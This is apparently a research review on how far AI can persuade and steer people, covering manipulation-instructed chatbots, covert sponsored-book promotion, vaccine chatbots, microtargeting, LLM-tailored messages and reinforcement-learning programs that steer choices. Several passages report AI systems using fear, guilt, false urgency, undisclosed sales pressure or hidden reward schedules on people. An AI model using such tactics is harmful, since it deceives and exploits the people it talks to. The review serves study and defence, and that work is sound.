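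Telling the AI to manipulate people made no detectable difference on any of the behavioural tests. The researchers gave it the same goal in two versions of the experiment, but in one they told it to use techniques such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative cue in the first version and 8.8% in the second. The instructions to manipulate did change some beliefs more, for instance by getting more people to switch their preferred supplement.

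Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more belief change. These correlations may not be causal, because the AI adapted each conversation to the participant and may have used fear and guilt mainly when someone was resisting.

Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to make commitments on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This is a further sign that opinions and actions don't always change together. However, the comparison pooled people who had talked to the AI with people who had read the cards, so it may show how readily people in each country make such commitments rather than how strongly AI influences them.

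### Choosing a product and paying for it

Shopping experiments show how much depends on what the AI asks for. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers randomly marked one in five displayed books as sponsored, so a shopper who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column of the table scores how well participants could identify the promoted books, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

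| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI chat, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI chat, told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

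Persuasion by AI raised the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored product by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search engine, or one extra sponsored choice for every two or three shoppers. By that measure, the AI was about as effective as antibiotics are against a bladder infection. The researchers detected no difference between the five models they tested. Labels reduced the effect by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance.

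The researchers then offered each participant $1 instead of the book, which cost at least $2.99. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Although Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the chat would increase this share, they interpret the result as a sign of real conviction, since people pushed into a book they didn't want should have been quicker to take the money. That seems fair, but the AI also didn't make people value the book more.

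These results are compatible because a shopper who is going to choose a book anyway loses little by taking the one the AI recommends, especially if several would do equally well, whereas giving up a dollar is a small but real cost. The AI also seems to have influenced choices largely by making the alternatives look worse. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly, although the researchers didn't vary these tactics at random. AI may therefore be far better at influencing what people buy with money they already mean to spend than at getting them to spend more, at least in a single session with inexpensive goods.

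### Vaccination

Vaccination takes more effort than any of these actions, because people have to make an appointment and travel to it. Trials of vaccine chatbots have produced very different results.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. The parents' children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, or the parents weren't sure whether they had. Some parents talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes about their main reason for not vaccinating, and others read a government leaflet. Compared with no intervention, the chatbot raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by up to 0.48 standard deviations and the leaflet raised it by 0.53. Neither increased reported vaccinations over the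 next 45 days, clicks on a link to book an appointment, or donations to an immunisation charity.

The trial was too small to establish that parents' intentions failed to lead to vaccinations, although it looks that way. About 9% of the parents still answering surveys on day 45 reported that their child had been vaccinated. With around 220 parents in each group, only a difference of more than 5 percentage points would have been statistically significant. Sehgal and colleagues also point out that 45 days may be too short for parents to arrange a visit, and that a conversation doesn't remove practical obstacles.

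A larger trial in China did find a difference. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes, half of which got two weeks' access to a chatbot based on a large language model. The final analysis included 2,671 parents of girls. In the chatbot classes, 7.1% of parents booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% in the other classes, or about one extra family for every 19 given access. Most of the gain was in bookings, as only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group had received the vaccine within the two weeks.

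The chatbot did not detectably change the share of parents willing to vaccinate or the share with high confidence in the vaccine. More than seven in ten were already willing at the start, so the chatbot seems to have mobilised them, much as the petition AI mobilised supporters. It also got many more parents to consult a health professional (49.1% against 17.6%), which may have led to some of the bookings. By contrast, the parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial began with an average likelihood of vaccinating of only 27 out of 100, so a chatbot had to change many of their minds before they would act.

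Longer exposure is a less likely explanation for the difference, because although the Chinese parents had access for two weeks, the typical user logged in once, for about three minutes. The trials also differed in other ways, such as the involvement of the children's schools.

The Chinese result is close to that for the hard action in the invented example, where the share who act rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. The same push produces a smaller gain when the action is hard, so the push in the Chinese study could have been at least as strong as the one in the petition experiments, even though the gain in percentage points was only about a quarter as large.

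The largest effect came from a much simpler system, an app whose chatbot followed pre-written scripts and didn't use a language model. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested the app among 610 South Asian adults in Hong Kong. It helped people find a vaccination centre and book an appointment, sent reminders, and could connect them to a human assistant. By the end of the programme, 57.8% of the app group had been vaccinated against flu, compared with 1.3% of people on the waiting list.

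That gap of more than 56 points is larger than the effect of almost any medicine, so it deserves some suspicion. Wong and colleagues recruited through six community organisations and assigned people in clusters. Their estimate of the relative effect, a 44-fold increase, is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval from 8 to 255. They also cite another Hong Kong chatbot, for people aged 65 and over, with a much smaller difference in vaccination (50.5% against 35.5%).

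The same app had no detectable effect on COVID-19 vaccination, which reached only 2.0%, even though people's stated intention to have that vaccine rose. Making something easier to book evidently isn't enough when people don't much want it. About three-quarters of the participants had caught COVID-19 in the past year, and many may have seen little need for another dose.

### Voting

Voting is more like vaccination than like signing a petition, since a voter has to remember the date and go to a polling station, perhaps weeks after the conversation. The election experiments show that AI can change which candidate people say they prefer, but some of those people may never vote. A campaign could also gain votes by getting its own supporters to turn out, and the petition results suggest that supporters are easier to persuade to act. Hackenburg and colleagues note some precedent in text messaging,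 where volunteers' conversations with voters have measurably affected voters' behaviour.

We can't infer a gain in turnout from a 20-point gain in signatures, because participants could sign the petition with one click while the conversation was fresh. An AI would probably raise turnout more by reminding supporters on election day and telling them where to vote than by arguing with them a month earlier.

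## Whether knowing the person makes influence more precise

A psychiatrist who knew which antidepressant would suit which patient could do more good with the drugs that already exist. Advertisers and political campaigns hope for something similar from **microtargeting**, which means using data about people to tailor messages to individuals or narrow groups. If it worked well, AI could influence people more precisely without becoming more persuasive on average. That hope depends on four assumptions:

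- People differ in which message moves them most.
- The data a campaign can obtain predict those differences.
- Someone, or some AI model, can write the right message for each person.
- The matched messages do better than sending everyone the best single message.

### What a matched message has to beat

Suppose a city wants support for a new tram line and has written two leaflets, one about cleaner air and one about shorter journeys. The table gives invented figures for how many points each leaflet adds to support.

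| | Cleaner air | Shorter journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Younger residents | 10 | 7 |
| Older residents | 8 | 9 |

If the two groups are the same size, giving each group its better leaflet raises support by 9.5 points on average, and giving each its worse leaflet raises it by 7.5. An experiment that compared matched with mismatched leaflets would therefore show a 2-point benefit from matching. But the city could gain 9 points by sending everyone the leaflet about cleaner air, so matching adds only half a point. It adds even less if the city has to guess people's ages. If the city guessed right less than 75% of the time, it would do better to send everyone the cleaner-air leaflet.

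More generally, we can split the effect of a message on a person into three parts:

effect = how persuadable the person is + how good the message is + how well the two fit

Tailoring a message helps only if different messages work best for different people. If the leaflet about cleaner air added 5 points among older residents and the other leaflet added 2, instead of 8 and 9, younger residents would be much easier to persuade than older ones. But the leaflet about cleaner air would work best for both groups, so knowing people's ages wouldn't help the city choose a leaflet. Similarly, an AI could change opinions a great deal on average and be no more persuasive when it knew whom it was talking to.

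### Personality-matched advertising

Personality is a popular basis for microtargeting because people leave many clues to it online. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites evidence that an algorithm given 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. But this is only useful to an advertiser if personality predicts which advertisement will work on that person.

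Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested this with real Facebook campaigns. They couldn't target personality directly, so they targeted people who had liked pages associated with a trait, such as "Stargate" for introversion. One campaign sold beauty products to women, using advertisements written for introverts or extraverts. Another promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience, which reflects a preference for novelty over convention. The table shows how many people bought a product or installed the app per 100,000 reached.

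| Audience | Advertisement written for them | Advertisement written for the opposite type |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty products) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (beauty products) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

In the beauty campaign, people who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as people who saw a mismatched one. The absolute gain was about one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. A gain that small can be worthwhile for a retailer because online advertisements cost little per person, but it is far from control over anyone's behaviour.

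Comparing matched with mismatched advertisements also makes matching look more effective than it is. If the retailer had shown everyone the introverts' advertisement, it would have sold about 13.6 products per 100,000 people at these rates, against 15.1 with matching. The gain over the best single advertisement is therefore 11%, not 54%. All of it comes from the extraverts, and the difference among them (117 purchases against 90, from audiences of similar size) could be chance. For the crossword app, the advertisement aimed at people low in openness did at least as well as the other with both audiences, so matching gained nothing over showing that advertisement to everyone.

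In the last campaign, Matz and colleagues advertised a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience. A relaxing message had an installation rate of 0.37%, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual energetic one. They tested the messages on only one kind of audience, so the relaxing one might have done better with anybody, although they report further analysis suggesting that this wasn't the whole explanation.

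Eckles and colleagues raised the more basic objection that Facebook may not have shown the different advertisements to comparable people. The platform's algorithm looks for users likely to respond to each advertisement, so it might show one advertisement to keen shoppers among the introverts and another to less interested introverts. The difference in sales would then partly reflect who saw each advertisement. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team accepted that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies but thought them unlikely to explain this pattern of results.

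Later evidence shows that the problem is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared campaigns. Most of the researchers work for Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta randomly decides which campaign each user is eligible to see, but its algorithm then chooses whom to reach. In these tests, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, compared with only 0.16% in tests of one campaign against no campaign. Burtch and colleagues point out that uneven delivery is deliberate and shows advertisers how a campaign will perform in practice. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) likewise advises that such tests can help an advertiser predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform, but don't support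 causal conclusions as a randomised experiment would.

The 2017 results are suggestive at best, because uneven delivery could still explain them. The matched advertisement did better in four of the five comparisons, but if uneven delivery had pushed each comparison in a random direction, at least four would have favoured matching about 19% of the time.

Cambridge Analytica made this kind of targeting notorious. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports that the consulting firm used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target political advertisements during the 2016 American presidential election. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* adds that its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the firm's supposed success at exploiting people's psychological vulnerabilities to change their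 votes, and that the firm closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. None of this establishes that the targeting changed the result of an election, or even many votes, which would take a controlled comparison rather than a firm's sales pitch. Misusing people's data is wrong whether or not it works. A press report said that one of the 2016 campaigns had used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but Matz and colleagues described this as uncertain.

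### Tailoring by language models

A language model can now write a different message for each recipient in seconds, work that campaigns until recently had to pay people to do. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested such messages in seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. They gave early versions of ChatGPT very short instructions, such as to write an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and found that people usually preferred messages written for their own type.

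The preferences were modest. Extraversion had a standardised effect of 0.40 on preference for the extraverts' advertisement among 120 people, and 0.29 in a repetition with 471. An effect of 0.29 explains roughly 8% of the differences in preference, even though personality was measured with a questionnaire rather than guessed from online data. Agreeableness made no detectable difference, and neither did matching exercise appeals to people's motivation. In a preregistered study where each person saw only one version of each message, people rated the matching messages as more effective, but matching didn't detectably increase how much they were willing to pay for the phone or donate to a politician. Six of the seven studies compared messages written for different types of people, which doesn't show whether matching beats a good general message.

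Hackenburg and Margetts collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word arguments for participants, some using up to nine of these facts, some using false facts about the participant, and some using no personal facts. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with no message.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false facts | No personal data |
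|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All four | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

In the NATO row, tailored messages did much better than falsely tailored ones but worse than the general message, so two research teams could reach opposite conclusions about tailoring depending on which comparison they made. On digital privacy, tailoring looks slightly better than the general message, but false tailoring did just as well, so the fit between message and reader can't be the reason. Overall, the difference between the tailored and general messages was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better for tailoring, which leaves little room for a large benefit.

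Participants could partly tell the difference. Those who read a correctly tailored message were more likely to say it would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves, but also 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written it. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may have little to do with a reader's background. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a group believes, or reduce its members to a stereotype that many of them find off-putting.

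A year later, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a more alarming result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Participants spent about ten minutes debating questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this data than against a human without it. Robert West, one of the researchers, called this "Cambridge Analytica on steroids" in *AI's new power of persuasion*, an EPFL article about an earlier version of the study.

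The 81.2% increase, however, reflects both replacing a human with an AI and adding personal data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be chance. Dividing one result by the other (1.812 by 1.219) suggests that the personal data alone raised the odds by about 49%. That estimate is very imprecise because each of the four conditions had only 150 debates, and the reported p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 117%. Human debaters with the same data did no better than those without it.

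The two changes are easy to confuse. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to a "consensus on the decisive role of personalization" and cites the 81.2% as evidence. There is much less agreement among other researchers. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) call the benefits of microtargeting well established in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. In three studies, they found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political advertisements matched to personality. But in the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data added only 0.4 points.

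The evidence from real donations is also mixed. In two experiments, each with about 650 Americans, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed readers six short appeals from cancer charities. Some were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. Readers could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. They report that tailored appeals raised more in one experiment and that falsely tailored appeals raised less in the other. Because all six appeals competed for the same 10 cents, a better-matched appeal may have partly taken money from the other charities instead of making people more generous.

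Akbulut and colleagues suggest that findings conflict partly because researchers define and carry out personalisation differently. Results also depend on what researchers measure. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donations. Studies are therefore more likely to favour tailoring if they ask whether people like a message rather than whether it changed their minds or behaviour.

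Message length might also explain some of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument may have mattered a lot. An AI that makes dozens of claims in a conversation is likely to include one that suits a particular person, even if it knows nothing about them. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why personal data added so little in the larger experiments, where the AI could say much more.

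Taken together, the trials are consistent with a small average benefit from tailoring, though the gains may be larger in some settings. They don't support the idea that personal data make a moderately persuasive AI precise.

### Why similar responses limit tailoring

People who disagree strongly about politics can still respond to an argument in much the same way. Suppose that Democrats rate a policy 70 out of 100 and Republicans rate it 30. If a message moves them to 75 and 35, it has worked equally well on both groups, even though they are still 40 points apart. That gap doesn't show how either group would respond to a message, though campaigners may take it as a sign that they need two.

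The evidence suggests this pattern is common. In the advertising experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, effects were small whatever the audience. Hackenburg and Margetts describe wider research in which political messages move people with different demographic traits in broadly similar ways. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, likewise summarises the effects of political advertisements as "small and uniform". If every group moves by a similar amount in the same direction, a campaign gains more by finding a better argument for everyone than a special one for each group. This is true even if the average effect is large, because making a message stronger for everyone doesn't change which message works best for whom.

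Hackenburg and Margetts describe a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues as the most extensive evaluation of political microtargeting up to that time. It found that targeted messages had a significant advantage over untargeted ones, though the size of the advantage depended on the issue. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting by one attribute gave as much advantage as targeting by more. MIT Sloan gives ideology, age and moral values as examples of attributes that added nothing in combination. Hackenburg and Margetts found much the same with GPT-4. Each additional fact about the reader added 0.13 points, which could be due to chance, and messages based on nine facts were not detectably more persuasive than messages based on one. Increasing the "dose" of personal data beyond the first fact therefore seems to make little difference.

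There is a better case for targeting whom to contact than for tailoring what to tell them. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on social media relies too heavily on averages, and cites a large field experiment in which a campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected it differently in different groups. A campaign that knew which groups would respond as it wished could send one message to only those groups. In the petition experiments, the AI won signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause, so knowing who the supporters are could be very useful to a campaign even without tailored messages.

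### How many people it takes to find out

Small differences between groups are also hard to detect, which makes it difficult to learn which message suits whom. Suppose that researchers randomly give half of *N* people a message, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The uncertainty (standard error) in the average effect is

2σ / √*N*

To compare men with women, the researchers must estimate the effect separately in each half of the sample. Halving the number of people multiplies the standard error by √2, and subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies it by √2 again. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice as large:

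4σ / √*N*

A study estimates the difference in effect between men and women with twice the error of its estimate of the average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, researchers need to cut the error to a quarter to have the same chance of detecting it. Error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so they need 16 times as many people.

For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 29 points, a trial needs about 264 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point average effect at the usual significance level. It needs about 4,200 to detect a 5-point difference in the effect between two groups. If the average effect is only 1 point, like that of a typical campaign advertisement, the trial needs about 26,000 people to detect it and about 420,000 to detect a half-point difference between the groups.

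The factor of 16 assumes that the two groups are equally large, that half of each group receives the message, and that scores vary equally in all conditions. Other assumptions usually raise the factor. If one group is only a tenth of the sample, it is about 44. If the difference between groups is a tenth of the average effect instead of half, it is 400. Researchers also have to choose the groups in advance, because they will find false differences if they search through many traits. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring worked better on people aged 46 or older, but not on groups defined by five other traits. If tailoring worked equally well on everyone, six independent tests would still produce at least one false difference about 26% of the time.

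Their trial also shows how hard it is to detect a small benefit from tailoring. With 8,587 participants, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.2 points between tailored and general messages, which is half the effect of the general message. Detecting a 1-point advantage with the same design would take around 86,000 people. An advantage of that size could matter in a close election, but most published experiments would miss it.

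Even a perfect estimate for a group wouldn't show how one member of it will respond. Two women of the same age, party and personality may react differently to the same argument, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison on the same person, as the blood pressure researchers did with tablets. If a woman's rating of a policy varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points from one occasion to the next, detecting a 5-point effect on her would take about 63 occasions with the message and 63 without. Detecting a 2.5-point difference between the effects of two messages on her would take about 250 occasions with each.

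These figures assume that earlier occasions don't affect later ones, which is more realistic for simple prompts than for arguments. An app that reminded Maya to walk on randomly chosen days could collect 126 observations of her in about four months, but a political campaign may get only one conversation with each voter.

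## Systems that learn from a person's responses

A doctor can find the right dose of a blood pressure drug for a patient by measuring the pressure and adjusting the dose. Tailored messages aren't adjusted this way, but an adaptive system uses a person's response to choose its next action. It might therefore find what works on someone without data on their age, political party or personality.

Some writers use the term **hypernudge** for a nudge that a system keeps adjusting in this way. In health research, a **just-in-time intervention** is support that an app delivers when the person seems to need it and can act on it, such as a suggestion to walk after an hour of sitting.

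### How the loop works

Suppose Maya's app can send her a walking prompt several times a day. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, describes the app's task in four terms:

- The **state** is the information available when the app makes a decision, such as the time, the weather, how long Maya has been sitting and how many prompts she has had that day.
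- The **action** is what the app does. It can send prompt A ("A walk would clear your head"), send prompt B ("Your usual route takes 12 minutes") or send nothing.
- The **reward** is the number that the designers set the system to maximise. Here it is 1 if Maya walks for at least ten minutes in the next half hour, and 0 if she doesn't.
- The **policy** is the rule that picks an action in each state, for example "send prompt B on dry afternoons when she has been sitting for an hour".

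After each prompt, the app revises its estimate of how often that prompt works:

new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / number of times tried

If prompt A has worked on three of nine occasions and works on the tenth, the estimate rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

The app must also decide how often to try the prompt that currently looks worse. Suppose prompt A gets Maya to walk 30% of the time and prompt B 40%. After ten tries of each, A would have the better record about 24% of the time. An app that always sent the apparent winner could then keep sending A for a long time, because it would learn nothing more about B. One remedy is to choose between the prompts at random one time in ten. Once the app has identified B as the better prompt, these random choices would make Maya miss only about one walk in every 200 prompts.

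A more efficient method is for the app to match how often it sends each prompt to the probability, given the evidence so far, that the prompt is the best one. If A has worked four times out of ten and B three times out of ten, and the app began with no assumptions about either, there is about a one in three chance that B is really better. The app would therefore send B about a third of the time, and less often if the evidence against it grew.

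So far the example treats every prompt as a separate gamble. Reinforcement learning can also maximise the total reward over weeks, which lets it account for the chance that a third prompt today will make Maya ignore all of tomorrow's. This is harder because the system must work out which of many earlier actions caused a later result.

### Steering choices in simple games

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) was an early demonstration that such systems can steer people. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and earned one cent whenever their choice produced a smiley face. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would pay. It was designed to get people to choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. However, it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't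 simply pay people for choosing the target.

Training the program on real people would have taken far too many games, so Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 earlier players and trained the program against this simulated player. When 157 new people played, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The program had reached 76.4% against the simulated player, so it had less influence on real people.

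The program worked largely by hiding rewards. It assigned the target's rewards to moments when the player was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose it. Both squares had the same number of rewards, but players saw mostly the target's. This tactic depends on a good model of the player. A program trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data got the simulated human to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

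In a second game, players had to press a key when they saw common shapes but hold back when they saw rare ones. Another program changed when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were, and the average number of errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7 per 350 trials. This program didn't respond to individual players, so the result shows the effect of a well-chosen sequence without a feedback loop.

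The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of 20 units to give a partner. The amount tripled, and the partner chose how much to return. A program that played the partner and maximised its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A second program, trained to equalise earnings, narrowed the gap between the two sides, which suggests that the same method can be used for or against the person it steers.

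Machine learning may not be necessary for this kind of steering. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-designed rule that beat every other entry in an academic competition based on the two-square game. The rule rewarded players for every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, creating a pattern. If players tried the other square, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as in the 2020 experiment.

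The standardised effect was 1.16, larger than that of most medicines. This is the average score's distance from 50% divided by the standard deviation between players, which must therefore have been about 17 percentage points. If the players' scores followed a bell curve, about one in eight chose the target less than half the time.

Players also had almost no reason to resist being steered. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else, a difference worth about three cents. Like the shoppers who accepted a sponsored book, they were choosing between options of nearly equal value to them. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, but they also think a better-designed rule could produce a larger one.

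*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' paper on the competition, reports that reward schedules based on mathematical models of choice worked better than schedules based on psychological intuition. According to Technion UK (2025), the best schedule used a model called CATIE. The success of the hand-designed rule, which was based on intuition, seems to conflict with this finding, probably because the organisers were comparing schedules fixed in advance, whereas the rule responded to each choice. The two versions of the rule beat a leading fixed schedule by roughly 5 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from adapting to the player, but the rule also used a different psychological idea, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

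Some people are easier to steer this way than others, and these differences may be partly predictable. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed a two-option game and a key-pressing game like those of 2020 and classed 36% of people as resistant. How people chose before the manipulation predicted how strongly it affected them (correlation −0.60). A company could use such a measure to find easy targets, but George and colleagues propose using it to protect people, by checking records of users' choices for signs that someone is engineering their rewards.

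### Why prediction is not control

The 2020 experiment needed a new model of human choice for each game. A general model could make it easier to plan influence in new situations. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Centaur. The researchers trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some new kinds of experiment, including a game with three options, after training on games with two options or more than three.

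Centaur's predictions are better than those of specialised models but far from certain. Binz and colleagues report an average error score of 0.44 for Centaur and 0.56 for the specialised models. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a 64% chance to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models (both are geometric averages). Centaur can also reproduce the mixture of strategies in a population, but that is different from predicting which strategy a particular person will use.

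*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism by which people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can match people's answers without reaching them as people do. These objections may not matter for forecasting familiar behaviour, but they matter more for controlling behaviour, because a system that intervenes may create situations unlike any in its training data. A model that has captured the real causes of people's behaviour is more likely to remain accurate in those situations.

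Who supplied the training data also matters. Whalen notes in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that the data came mainly from educated people in industrialised Western countries. Binz told him that other researchers still needed to validate the model.

A system may predict a person's behaviour accurately without being able to change it. Suppose that Maya walks on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet days, whether or not her app prompts her. The app can use the weather to predict whether she will walk with 90% accuracy, but its prompts have no effect. Her brother walks on 60% of the days when he gets a prompt and 40% of the days when he doesn't, whatever the weather. The app can predict whether he will walk with only 60% accuracy, but its prompts raise his chance of walking by 20 percentage points. To control behaviour, a system needs an estimate of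 how its actions change the outcome, and the most reliable way to get one is to randomise those actions.

A steering program that learns from a simulated person may also exploit errors in the simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that such a program can push the simulated player into situations absent from the original data, where the simulation is a poor guide to what people would do. This may help explain the drop from 76.4% to 70%, although they suggest that differences between the two groups of participants could also be responsible.

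People can also respond to the system itself. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using machine learning to design economic and social rules, points out that participants who know a system is learning from their behaviour may try to influence what it learns. Maya could ignore every morning prompt for a fortnight so that the app stops sending them. A patient can refuse a tablet, but she can't deliberately change how her blood vessels respond to it in order to get a lower dose.

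### Prompts in daily life

Researchers can test whether a prompt works in ordinary life by running a **micro-randomised trial**, which repeatedly randomises whether each person receives the prompt. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, the HeartSteps trial tested suggestions to walk on 37 adults for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion suited to the person's circumstances, but it sent nothing if sensors showed the person was already walking. That allows at most 210 decisions per person and 7,770 in total, so even a small trial can estimate an average effect reasonably well.

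*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the plan for a later trial, reports that HeartSteps suggestions raised the average step count by 24% compared with no suggestion. The app made decisions only about two and a half hours apart, so this figure compares short periods with and without a prompt and doesn't mean that people walked 24% more each day. The effect was strongest near the start and didn't last consistently through the six weeks. The same plan describes similar fading in DIAMANTE, a six-week student study in which motivational texts raised daily steps. In both studies, the prompts became less effective while people were still receiving them, whereas a blood pressure drug keeps working for as long as the patient takes it.

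The HeartSteps app decided at random when to send prompts, so its result shows that prompts can work, but not that learning makes them work better. Testing whether learning helps requires comparing an adaptive system with a similar one that doesn't adapt. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) describes such a trial. For ten weeks, one group received daily step goals that a learning system adjusted to each person, while the other had a constant goal of 10,000 steps. The researchers adapted the goals because of evidence that a fixed goal can discourage people and even reduce their activity. However, a trial with 64 people can measure the benefit only roughly. The margin of error on a standardised difference would be about 0.5 either way, which is larger than the effect of a typical drug.

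An app that tries to learn about one person has even less information. In an invented example, an app decides five times a day whether to send Maya a prompt. She takes 250 steps on average in the half hour after a decision, with a standard deviation of 400, and a prompt adds 60 steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance level, the app would need about 700 occasions with a prompt and 700 without, which would take more than nine months. By then the effect may have worn off. The app could act on weaker evidence, but it would make more mistakes. Learning which of two prompts works better would probably take longer still.

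The app can learn faster by starting from other people's data. It will then quickly learn what works on the average user, but it will take longer to learn how Maya differs. That delay matters little if people respond to prompts as similarly as they seem to respond to political messages.

Missing data make the problem worse, because people stop wearing trackers and ignore apps. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* excluded people who had never interacted with the HeartSteps app, leaving 27 of the 37 participants. The protocol for its year-long successor, HeartSteps II, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, asked people to wear a tracker for at least ten hours every day. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* later modelled ten participants individually. They were selected for having enough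 data, but the criteria still allowed up to 40% of the key measurements to be missing. An adaptive system will tend to learn most about diligent users, who may need the least help.

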